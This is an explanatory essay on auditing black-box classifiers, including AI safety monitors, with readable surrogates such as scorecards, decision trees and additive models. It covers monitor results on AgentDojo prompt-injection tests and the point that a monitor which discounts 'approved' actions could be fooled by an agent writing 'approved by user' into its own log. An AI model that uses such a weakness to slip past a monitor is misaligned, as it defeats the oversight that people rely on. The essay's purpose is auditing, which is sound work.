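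The most extreme result comes from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an AI agent reads documents or messages containing planted malicious instructions. Monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. However, Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over groups of up to ten attempts at the same case, and warns against treating the two as a matched pair. The test also fell short of the planned minimum of 40 positive cases, and zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. No negative case exceeded the threshold either, so the monitor failed at least partly because the threshold was too high for the test data.

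In another experiment, Gao trained a refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% instead of over the whole curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that setting. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%. The experiment therefore shows that AUROC and performance at a given setting can move in opposite directions, but not that this kind of training reliably improves monitors.

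### What counts as one false alarm

False alarms build up over the steps of a task, just as false readings can build up over the tokens of a conversation in GAVEL. Suppose a monitor checks every step of a ten-step task and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each harmless step. The chance that one step passes quietly is 0.95. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

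1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 20 steps it is 64%. To keep the rate at 5% for a ten-step task, the company would need a per-step rate of about 0.5%.

Without independence, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if false alarms always occur on every step of a task together, to 50%, if no task has more than one. The reviewer therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone. This matters for surrogates because a card and a monitor with equal rates per step can have very different rates per task. An item like "falls outside the assigned task" may apply to every step of a task, so the card's false alarms would cluster. At 2% per step, ten-step tasks would have a false-alarm rate of 2% if the alarms were perfectly clustered and 18% if they were independent. If people review whole tasks, the reviewer should calculate both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate by task.

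In Gao's AgentDojo results, the text monitor detected 36% of positive cases at the 5% setting with one attempt per case and a newly set threshold, but only 5% with ten attempts per case. The 36% figure rests on only 14 positive cases, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The number of independent harmless cases limits which false-alarm rates the reviewer can certify. Suppose she sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases and flags only what scores higher. She would be fooled if the true false-alarm rate above that threshold were more than 5%. For that to happen, all m cases must have missed the top 5% of harmless scores, and the probability of this is 0.95^m. To be 95% confident, she needs

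0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

She therefore needs at least 59 cases. A 10% limit requires 29, a 2% limit 149 and a 1% limit 299. With fewer, she can't get that assurance from any threshold taken from the data, however well the model separates the cases. In a fourth set of tests, on a web-browsing agent, Gao had 23 independent negative cases for setting thresholds. The monitors had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87, but Gao set no threshold and didn't count the lack of false alarms that followed as a success.

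The minimum number of negative cases allows only the strictest threshold, which may catch very little. More cases allow a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, Gao could set the threshold no lower than the highest score with 69 negative cases, the second highest with 100 and the twelfth highest with 372. The high-stakes messages had 69 negative cases, which probably explains some of the poor detection on them.

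The cases must also be independent, so messages from one session don't count separately. If the reviewer's 9,900 harmless messages came from 100 harmless sessions, she could certify a per-session limit of 5% but not 2%. Because totals can tie, if the highest harmless total on her card is 3 points, the guarantee applies to a card that flags at 4 or more, not at 3.

The calculation assumes that later cases resemble those used to set the threshold. In AgentDojo, a threshold set on 100 negative cases should have given a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%, but 14 of the 75 negative cases in the test (18.7%) exceeded the threshold. Gao estimates that a result at least that bad would occur about 1 time in 570 if both sets came from the same source. The test tasks probably differed in some way that affected the monitor. A reviewer who sees such a jump should use recent cases to set new thresholds for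 both the monitor and the card before comparing their detection rates.

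## Which classifiers a short rule can match, and at what cost

Some of the loss from approximating a black box with a scorecard comes from poorly chosen items or poor fitting, and a better builder can recover it. The rest comes from the scorecard's form. A scorecard adds up points for its items, so no choice of points can reproduce a classifier in which one item reverses the meaning of another.

### When one item reverses another

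Suppose a monitor checks whether the office agent handles file deletions as instructed. It has two yes/no inputs: whether the task asks for a deletion and whether the agent deletes the file. It raises an alarm when exactly one is true, because the agent has then either deleted a file without being asked or failed to delete one when asked. A card gives *a* points for the request and *b* points for the deletion.

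| Task asks for deletion | Agent deletes | Monitor | Card's total | Total with a third item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Alarm | a | 1 |
| No | Yes | Alarm | b | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No alarm | a + b | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the card's AUROC against the monitor's alarms depends on four comparisons, each between a case that raises an alarm and one that doesn't. The ignored request (total *a*) scores above the "no, no" case if *a* is positive, and above the "yes, yes" case if *b* is negative. The unrequested deletion (total *b*) scores above "no, no" if *b* is positive, and above "yes, yes" if *a* is negative. The card therefore gets exactly one of the two comparisons that depend on *a* right, or ties both if *a* is zero, and the same is true of *b*. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever points the builder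 chooses. With a third item, "both are true", worth −2 points, and 1 point for each of the others, the AUROC is 1. The third item is the product of the first two, so statisticians call it a product or interaction term.

A card with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful at a particular threshold. If each item is worth 1 point and the alarm goes off at 1 point or more, the two-item card catches both kinds of mismatch and wrongly flags only the requested deletions, so it agrees with the monitor in three of the four combinations. Its AUROC is poor because the requested deletions get the highest total.

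The AUROC also depends on how common the combinations are. In most office work, nobody asks for a deletion and none happens. If that describes 90% of the cases without an alarm, the same two-item card has an AUROC of 0.90, which might satisfy a reviewer. But the card still gives its highest total to every deletion that the agent carried out as asked. This is probably one reason why additive rules do better on real data than the example suggests, and why their failures can be so concentrated in one kind of case.

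Other forms are inefficient for other patterns. If a classifier flags cases where an odd number of ten yes/no items are true, a decision tree needs 1,024 end points to match it. Vidal and Ferry describe *decision diagrams*, trees whose branches can merge again, which express such patterns compactly. For ten items, 19 questions are enough, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The rule "at least three of these six items" is a simple scorecard, with 1 point per item and a threshold of 3, but a tree needs 35 end points to express it. A reviewer who gets a bad fit from one form should try another before giving up on a readable rule.

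### What a tree can match in principle

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study which classifiers small decision trees can approximate. They start with a classifier and a fixed set of simple questions that the tree may ask. The tree's error is the share of cases where it disagrees with the classifier, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any case. For a given classifier and set of questions, they prove that exactly one of these holds:

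1. For some mix of cases, every tree's error stays above a certain level, however many questions it asks.
2. For every mix of cases, some tree gets the error as low as anyone likes, but no general limit on depth follows from the error wanted.
3. A single depth is enough for every mix of cases and every level of error.

The result requires a fairly limited set of questions, such as cut-offs on single measurements or straight cuts through the data. With richer sets, the depth in the third case might have to grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks, and Bressan and colleagues leave this question open.

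One example is a classifier that outputs "yes" for every case inside a ball. With two measurements per case, each case is a point on a plane and the ball is a circle.

If the tree can split only on a point's horizontal position, it can't distinguish two points on the same vertical line, one inside the circle and one outside. When half of the cases lie at each point, every such tree is wrong half the time. This is the first outcome, and adding more splits on horizontal position doesn't reduce the error.

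A tree that can cut along any straight line is an example of the second outcome. It can enclose the circle in a polygon that matches it as closely as anyone likes, but the more tightly the cases cluster around the circle's edge, the more sides the polygon is likely to need, and there is no limit to how close to the edge they can be.

If no case ever falls in a narrow ring just outside the circle, a polygon whose edges lie in that ring separates the two groups perfectly, however the remaining cases are spread. The polygon needs 8 sides if the ring's width is 10% of the circle's radius, 23 if it is 1%, and 71 if it is 0.1%. The number of sides is fixed for any given ring, so this is the third outcome.

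Nothing lies between the last two outcomes, such as a depth that grows gradually as the permitted error falls. The proof goes roughly as follows. If any general limit on depth exists, then some fixed depth gives trees that do slightly better than a coin toss on every mix of cases. When enough of these trees vote, the majority is right even where single trees are wrong. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, then copies of the third, and so on, turns the vote into one large tree. For limited sets of questions, the number of voting trees needed doesn't depend on the mix of cases or the permitted error.

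The large tree exists, but the theorem doesn't say how to find it, a question that Bressan and colleagues explicitly set aside. It may also be far too large to read. They give a limit on depth that holds even for rich sets of questions:

depth ≤ d / (2γ²) × ln(1 / (2ε))

Here d is the depth of the small trees, γ is how far their accuracy exceeds one half, and ε is the permitted error. If trees of depth three are right 60% of the time on every mix of cases, the formula guarantees 99% agreement at a depth of about 587. A much shorter tree may exist, but the formula gives no reason to expect one. The rule for the ball also gets longer as measurements are added. With 20 measurements instead of two, a flat-sided shape that fits inside a ring of 10% needs more than ten million sides.

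Even at a fixed depth, the best tree may use different splits when the mix of cases changes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a surrogate fitted to last year's cases will still match the same classifier this year.

Requiring a result to hold for every mix of cases is also much stricter than an audit needs. Even if very rare borderline cases put a monitor under the second outcome, a short tree might still match it on the company's actual work.

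### Telling a bad form from missing items

The theorem is much simpler for the reviewer, who has a fixed list of yes/no items. A tree can test every item, so it never needs to be deeper than the length of the list, and the second outcome can't occur. Either the monitor always gives the same output to cases with the same answers, or it uses something that isn't on the list and no rule built from the list can match it fully.

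She can find out which problem she has. Five items allow at most 32 combinations of answers, so she can sort her 600 cases into 32 groups. If a group contains 100 cases and the monitor flags 70 of them, every rule that uses only these five items must disagree with the monitor on at least 30. Adding up the smaller of the flagged and unflagged counts in each group gives the fewest disagreements that any rule on these items could have on this sample.

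Suppose the card disagrees with the monitor on 12% of cases. If the minimum is 3%, the items are good and most of the disagreement comes from adding them up, so an interaction like the one in the deletion example is likely. If the minimum is 11%, a more elaborate rule using the same items could reduce disagreement by at most one percentage point, so she needs different items. The method stops working for long lists, because with 40 items nearly every case would be alone in its group and the minimum would be close to zero for any monitor.

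### What scorecards lose on tabular data

Researchers have compared scorecards with other models mostly by how well they predict real outcomes, such as deaths or arrests, which doesn't directly measure the loss from imitating a black box. Real outcomes depend heavily on chance, which lowers every model's AUROC and makes simple and complex models look alike. A black box's outputs usually depend much less on chance, so a scorecard that predicts an outcome about as well as the black box may still miss much of the black box's behavior. In Liu and Yang's stroke-model audit, for example, a close imitation took dozens of terms.

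Predicting crime is one of the oldest uses of scorecards. Liu and colleagues trace it to Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chance of "making good" on parole. The RiskSLIM card for rearrest mentioned earlier had an AUROC of only about 0.7. Vidal and Ferry cite a finding that an opaque recidivism tool was no more accurate than people without expertise, so the card's low AUROC doesn't necessarily count against it.

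Cards for recidivism can at least be stable. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) fitted RiskSLIM five times to data from Kentucky, leaving out a different fifth of the cases each time. For drug offences and for violent offences within two years, all five cards were identical. Any two fits shared three quarters of their data, so this is weaker evidence than five separate samples would give, but it's still reassuring for anyone who wants to interpret the items.

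Rule lists are harder to compare by AUROC because CORELS, the program for fitting them, produces only yes/no decisions, which give a single operating point. A list's AUROC is therefore the average of its detection rate and one minus its false-alarm rate. A list that catches 70% of positive cases with a 30% false-alarm rate gets 0.70, while a scorecard with the same rates at one threshold can get more because it also ranks cases on either side of that threshold. Comparing their detection rates at the list's false-alarm rate is fairer.

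*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) reports a comparison on eight medical prediction tasks from two collections of hospital records. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every item is worth 1 point. The results below are AUROCs on patients held out from fitting.

| Task | AgentScore | FasterRisk | RiskSLIM | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
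|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| COPD | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Heart failure | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Cancer | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Lung | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Vasopressor use | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
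| Mean | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On average, the whole-number cards from FasterRisk and RiskSLIM had AUROCs 0.05 and 0.07 below the decision trees, while AgentScore's checklists were only 0.02 below. Results varied by condition: AgentScore beat the tree for atrial fibrillation and heart failure but was 0.06 below it for each of COPD and kidney injury. The comparison didn't include a black box such as boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees. A checklist could well fall more than 0.02 below a black box, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't expect checklists to consistently beat more flexible models.

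RiskSLIM's results for length of stay and vasopressors look odd. It may have run out of time before completing its proof, in which case the results are weak evidence about short cards in general. FasterRisk also has more cards to choose from, because it can rescale the points before converting them to probabilities.

### Better items or better points

AgentScore does well even with the simplest possible point values, so its advantage probably comes from its items. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM choose items from a fixed list of columns, while AgentScore has a language model propose new ones, including ratios of two measurements, changes over time, and combinations with "and" or "or". A program tests each proposed item on patient data and drops it if it discriminates poorly or covers nearly the same patients as an item already kept. A second language model rejects items that make no medical sense,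 a third assembles the checklist, and the program sets the checklist's threshold.

The combined items can do the work of the product term in the deletion example, though they take longer to read.

When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let a single language model write the checklists without tests on patient data, the mean AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. A reviewer who asks a language model for plausible items and skips the testing should expect a similar drop.

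One of the published checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It has four items:

- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years;
- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value;
- lung function at or below 30%;
- many days of intravenous antibiotics.

Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% condition, so that one measurement gives them 2 points. The checklist therefore contains, almost exactly, an older guideline that flags patients below 30%, and adds other ways to be flagged. Such overlaps are easy to see in a four-line checklist but nearly impossible to see in a large model, which is one of the main arguments for short rules.

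Equal points also make a card easier to use. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians pairs of cards and told them to assume both cards performed equally well. In 71% of judgments, the clinicians found the checklist easier to apply at the bedside than the FasterRisk card. An auditor at a desk needs this ease less, and it's rarely worth giving up discrimination to save her from multiplying by 3.

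### Additive models against boosted trees

Additive models, which fit a separate curve for each measurement and add the results, come much closer to black-box performance. In one comparison already mentioned, the additive model's AUROC was within 0.02 of the black box's.

Some of the gain comes from replacing straight lines with curves or steps. *FlagGAM* (2026) compares several readable models on heart disease, income and bank marketing data after damaging the test data. With half of the values missing, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from small trees, had AUROCs of 0.837, 0.879 and 0.751, compared with 0.763, 0.825 and 0.684 for logistic regression. FlagGAM, an additive model made of rules, was within 0.01 of the EBM on all three datasets. The difference from logistic regression was smaller when the damage was random noise instead of missing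 values, so part of it may come from how the models handle missing values.

The evidence comparing additive models with boosted trees is broader but less exact. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on 300 data sets and found that it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed comparably to the leading boosted trees. They also describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 data sets, in which additive models were competitive with black boxes, including random forests and boosted trees.

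The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes a term for every pair of inputs. Versions with only single-input terms did worse, so interactions between pairs apparently matter in real tables. Adding terms for three inputs brought no significant improvement in early experiments. But the pair terms make the model very long. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, and each surface has to be read along two axes at once. Even if each of these 210 plots is clear, a reader is unlikely to get an overall picture of the model from them.

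A model is easier to read if it includes only the few pairs that matter. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds these pairs using a black box called TabPFN. TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, which was trained on huge numbers of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each case, the method hides different combinations of inputs and records how TabPFN's prediction changes, to work out which inputs act together. It then gives the interactions it finds most often to an EBM, which learns from the true outcomes.

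On a collection of small data sets with numerical outcomes, they ranked six models by average error, where 1 is best:

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

The readable EBM usually beat boosted trees but not the foundation model. These tables had fewer than ten inputs and fewer than 2,000 cases, which probably favors simple models. Average ranks also don't show whether the differences were large enough to matter. PyGAM, another additive model, ranked below plain linear regression despite having the same interactions, so the fitting program can matter as much as the model's form.

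An auditor who can query a black box could use the same method to look for interactions before she fits a card, since it needs only the model's outputs. The resulting list is provisional, though. Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions using 500 cases, then recovered 82% of them with 200 cases and 75% with 400. FAST, the standard way of choosing pairs, was less stable, at 55% and 60%.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how additive models behave on unfamiliar cases. For 40 data sets with numerical outcomes, they removed a connected region from the training data and tested on it, using a search that made the region progressively harder. Their model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. This is encouraging for replacing a black box with an additive model, but it complicates using one to describe a black box. If the black box behaves erratically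 where it has seen little data, a smooth surrogate is likely to hide that. The surrogate's predictions could be more accurate than the black box's in the same region where it describes the black box worst.

### Replace the black box, or explain it?

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, because explanations are unreliable and the black box is often unnecessary. By her standard, a scoring system should look as if a person had written it without any data, yet be as accurate as any other model.

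There is reason to think a short rule can often match a black box, because on many tasks a large number of quite different models predict about equally well. Researchers call the models within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable error the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large, it may well contain a readable model. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that list every nearly optimal small decision tree for a data set, so a company that claims to need a black box can check whether a small tree comes close enough.

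I think the evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. My one large reservation is that "readable" covers everything from a four-item checklist to an additive model with 210 terms, and the strongest results come from the longer models. The short cards in the hospital comparison lost more accuracy, even against ordinary decision trees. Vidal and Ferry say that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where ensembles of many trees still dominate. A model too long to take in as a whole may still be much better than a black box, since a reader can inspect each curve and find a strange one, but it doesn't give an auditor the short description she wanted.

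Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where possible, but argue that in many situations complex models predict better and need explaining afterwards. How much better has to be measured, and the company usually has the data to do so. If a readable rule fitted directly to the labels, as in the three-model comparison above, comes within the reviewer's margin, the company should have to explain why it wants the black box.

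The more serious difficulty is that an auditor usually can't choose the model. She can recommend a replacement or refuse approval, but a court looking into a loan refused two years ago needs to know how the model in use at the time behaved. A new model with the same accuracy can't establish that because, as Vidal and Ferry note, equally accurate classifiers can disagree on a large share of individual cases. This variety makes it likely that a readable replacement exists, but the replacement is a poor guide to how the old model treated a particular person.

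Rudin's argument is weakest for text and images because it depends on input columns that are meaningful on their own. J-Miner's rules matched far fewer of the classifier's decisions when they used literal words than when they used readings from inside the classifier, and JudgeProfile needed a language model to supply its 87 attributes. A readable replacement for a text monitor would also need a component that extracts attributes from the text, and, as with GAVEL, auditors could inspect only the rule, not that component.

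One of the breast-biopsy cards from FasterRisk shows what a good arrangement might look like. Four of its five items describe the shape and margin of a lesion on an image. The card does no image recognition, so someone trained to read mammograms has to decide whether a margin is "spiculated". Medicine has spent a long time agreeing on what such words mean, but no comparable vocabulary exists yet for actions that look "deceptive" or emails that look "manipulative".

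## Using the approximation to find faults in the black box

One item on the reviewer's card takes off 2 points when a user approved the action. That may be sensible, or it may mean that anyone who can make a theft look approved can get it past the monitor. The reviewer can't tell from the card whether the monitor has this fault, because approved actions are probably more routine than others, and the monitor could be giving routine work low scores without reacting to the approval. She has to test the monitor itself to find out.

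### Turning a suspicious item into a test

First she needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. Each point on her card equals 1 in log-odds, so an approval should lower the monitor's log-odds by about 2. The monitor gave a score of 0.92, or log-odds of 2.44, to the action that copied a password to an outside server. If she adds an approval and changes nothing else, the score should fall to about 0.61.

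She then takes 50 logged actions that nobody approved and that she didn't use to fit the card. She sends the monitor three versions of each: the original, one with an approval added, and one with an irrelevant note of the same length, in case the monitor reacts to any added text. Before sending anything, she writes down what would count as a result, such as the approval lowering the score by at least 1 more, on average, than the irrelevant note does.

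| What happens to the scores | What she can report |
|---|---|
| They drop by about 2 on nearly every action | Approval lowers the monitor's score |
| They drop for uploads but not for other actions | Approval lowers the score for uploads only |
| They hardly move | Nothing about approval, since the item stands in for something else |
| The irrelevant note lowers them just as much | The monitor may react to added text, which needs its own test |

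A clear drop in the score isn't necessarily a fault. It may be reasonable for approval to lower the score if users can approve actions only on a separate, secure screen, but the drop is serious if the agent can write "approved by user" into its own log. The reviewer has to find out from the company which is the case. Her report should then give her conclusion and the test behind it, for example that adding an approval to 50 actions lowered 47 of the scores and cancelled 21 of 30 alarms.

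Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues use a similar test on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). To check whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, they add the mark to images that lack it and count how many predictions switch to the class that carried the mark in training. They treat the classifier as relying on the mark if more than 85% switch, and as sound if fewer than 10% do.

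It is harder to change only one thing in a text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search for biases in a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. The search produced candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and merged those that remained into six. For later retraining, a language model rewrote the worse answer in a pair to add one superficial cue while keeping its meaning and quality. A reviewer could make her test pairs this way, but she should read a sample of them, because a rewrite that makes an email more polite will often make it longer too.

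An item's name can also lead an auditor to the wrong test. In Gao and colleagues' rule for toxic comments, the variable "absolutely" counts towards toxicity, but it is a reading from inside the classifier and rarely coincides with the printed word. An auditor who added the word to some harmless comments and saw no change in the scores could rule out the word as a cause, but not the variable.

The more suspected faults a reviewer tests, the more false findings she should expect by chance. If she tests twenty and accepts any result that would occur by luck one time in twenty, she should expect about one false finding from a monitor with no faults. She can remove most false findings with few queries by repeating, on new actions, the tests that seemed to find a fault.

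### Auditing from a file of past scores

An auditor who can't query the black box needs another source of evidence. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for someone who has only a file with people's inputs, their risk scores and what later happened to them. It fits two additive models of the same form. One is a surrogate that imitates the scores, and the other, the outcome model, predicts what happened. The method has five steps:

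1. Convert the scores to the scale of the outcomes. In the Chicago police's data, for example, real risk hardly rose with the score below 350 and then climbed steeply. Without a conversion, the two models would differ because of the scale alone. Tan and colleagues fit a rising curve that makes the scores line up with the log-odds of the outcome.
2. Fit the surrogate to the converted scores by minimising the squared error.
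3. Fit the outcome model to the outcomes of the same people, using the same inputs.
4. Subtract one model's curve from the other's for each input. If s(x) is the surrogate's curve and o(x) the outcome model's, then d(x) = s(x) − o(x). A positive value means that the score treats people with that value as riskier than their outcomes justify.
5. Refit both models on many random splits of the data to see how much the curves vary. The 95% interval is

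d(x) ± 1.96 × √(Var s(x) + Var o(x) − 2 Cov(s(x), o(x)))

The covariance matters because both models use data on the same people, so some of their random errors cancel. Each interval applies to one value of an input, such as age 50, not to a whole curve. On a curve covering 60 ages, a few intervals could exclude zero by chance, although Tan and colleagues deliberately use a conservative variance estimate.

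They chose additive models because their curves can be subtracted, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. Scorecards would also work. The auditor could fit one to the black box's scores and another to the actual outcomes, using the same items and scale for both, and compare the points item by item.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to four data sets. The error below is the surrogate's RMSE without interaction terms.

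| Data | What the score predicts | Scale | Error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York stop-and-frisk | Weapon possession | 0–5 | 0.00 | The surrogate recovered the published points |
| Chicago police | Involvement in a shooting | 0–500 | 17.2 | It gave no weight to the eight inputs that the police say they don't use |
| Lending Club | Loan default | 2–36 | 2.60 | The score reflected the 2007–2008 housing crisis only weakly |
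| COMPAS | Reoffending | 1–10 | 2.01 | Scores and outcomes differed by age, race and gender |

The Chicago result tests the method better than the New York one, because the New York score was a simple sum. The police file had 16 inputs, and the surrogate's curves were flat for exactly the eight that the police say they leave out of the score, including race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those eight were not flat, so those inputs carried information about risk. An auditor with a reasonably complete file can therefore get some evidence that a score ignores an input, even when that input would have helped predict risk.

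Among Lending Club loans, a mortgage raised the risk of default more for those issued in 2007–2008 than for later ones. The surrogate showed a much smaller effect than the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its score slowly, but they could not confirm this from the file.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

The COMPAS surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on how risk varied with the number of earlier offences. They also agreed on how it varied with age between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, however, the surrogate showed low risk, while the outcome model showed risk about as high as at any age. The two curves separated again after 70. COMPAS also gave African Americans higher scores, and white defendants lower scores, than the outcomes justified. It overstated women's risk and understated men's.

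The age results are based on very few people. Of fewer than 7,000 cases, only 0.5% (fewer than 35) are over 70, and about 3% are between 18 and 20. Tan and colleagues also found that very young age interacts strongly with gender, type of charge and length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent interactions, its low scores for teenagers may be a crude way of lowering the predicted risk for some of them. Or its designers may have kept the formula simple at extreme ages, where outcomes vary a lot.

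The outcome model can also be wrong. An arrest record depends on whom the police arrest, and Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination against African Americans may have biased the outcomes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the files that the news organization ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Any error in the outcomes changes the outcome model's curves, and an auditor could easily mistake the change for a fault in the score.

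### Inputs that the auditor doesn't have

Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drug use and the auditor's file doesn't include them. The surrogate will then underestimate the scores of many drug users. If drug use also predicts reoffending, the outcome model will make larger errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors are positively correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and zero or nearly zero for the other three scores.

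Other evidence also points to missing inputs. Even a random forest, which can fit very complicated patterns, had an error of about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. More cases of the same kind would hardly have helped, since adding 3,000 people to the surrogate's fitting data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

However, the test can detect only inputs that also predict the outcome. If a lender's score penalised applicants for spelling mistakes that have nothing to do with repayment, the surrogate would make errors that the outcome model wouldn't, so the two models' errors would not be correlated. Auditors would most like to find irrelevant inputs like this one. A positive result isn't conclusive either, because two models of the same form may both fail to capture the same interaction.

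In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) identify the COMPAS inputs that outsiders lack. The COMPAS score combines age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from a questionnaire. Outsiders have all four items of the subscale on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues object to every attempt to explain COMPAS from the available inputs, including one that used an additive model. If age is correlated with the missing answers, a surrogate will use age as a proxy for them, and its age curve will be wrong.

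They avoided this by looking at the lowest scores at each age. Those scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers, whatever the missing subscales contribute for everyone else. The lower edge of a plot of scores against age should therefore show the effect of age alone. Under the formula in COMPAS's documentation, that edge would be a straight line. Instead, it fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The argument holds only if the data include at least one person with the least risky answers at most ages, and Rudin and colleagues could check this only for the subscales they had.

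The company's reply supports Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) on age. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, they quote the company as calling the published formula "clearly informal" and saying that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. They had found only a weak link between criminal history and the score, and the link looked somewhat clearer when they counted arrests. The link may therefore have looked weak partly because a column in their own data was wrongly defined.

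Even the number of inputs is in dispute. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that there are six, and that most of the 137 questionnaire items serve a separate assessment of people's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items used in the score for violent crime. Both could be right if one input summarises several questions, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

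Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. After they subtracted the effect of age, adding race reduced the error of boosted trees only from 0.520 to 0.506. But if two groups were equally large and their scores differed by a constant amount, that reduction would correspond to a gap of about 0.24, roughly the effect of four years of age on someone under 33. The small reduction in error is therefore weak evidence against Tan and colleagues' finding, though such a gap wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race, since the missing answers could also produce it.

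### Testing an auditor with planted flaws

People outside the company that makes COMPAS can't check whether an audit of it is correct, because they don't know what faults it actually has. Liu and Yang avoided this problem in a November 2026 preprint by adding the faults themselves. They trained eight models on 25 inputs recorded when patients entered the International Stroke Trial, using four kinds of model for each of two outcomes. The models all had AUROCs of about 0.79. They then made three copies of each model and added one fault to the output of each copy, which gave 32 models, 24 of them faulty.

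GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which had flaws. It could send made-up patients to the model and see the predicted log-odds, but nothing else. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool. Liu and Yang had set the judging rules beforehand, and a program applied them. A step counted as found only if GPT-6 Astra reported it in the right input, close to the right value and in the right direction.

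| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it | Checkable reports of this kind | Passed the check | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group scored too low | Women with loss of half the visual field | 24 of 24 | 55 | 34 | 18 |
| Reversed effect | Drowsy patients look safer than alert ones | 21 of 24 | 113 | 22 | 62 |
| Sudden step | Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 | 921 | 378 | 84 |

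The language model succeeded in 69 of 72 runs (96%), but its three runs on each model always agreed, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent runs would be. They amount to 23 successes in 24 models, with an interval of 80% to 99%. The language model missed only the smallest reversal, where the reversed effect was 0.29 in log-odds.

Of the 655 reports that failed the check, 412 described a real effect that was at least half the reported size but below the check's threshold of 0.25. Another 79 were true of some patients. The table shows that reports of reversed effects deserve the most suspicion. Of the 22 that passed, at least 21 must have been the planted reversals, so at most one of the roughly 90 other reports of reversals passed. In more than half of the checkable reports of reversals, the check found nothing of what was described.

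The order of the list was useful only for models with a flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed problems, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those. A reader who trusted the top item would have wrongly judged many sound models to be flawed. Checking that item first would have avoided most of these errors while still catching nearly all of the planted flaws.

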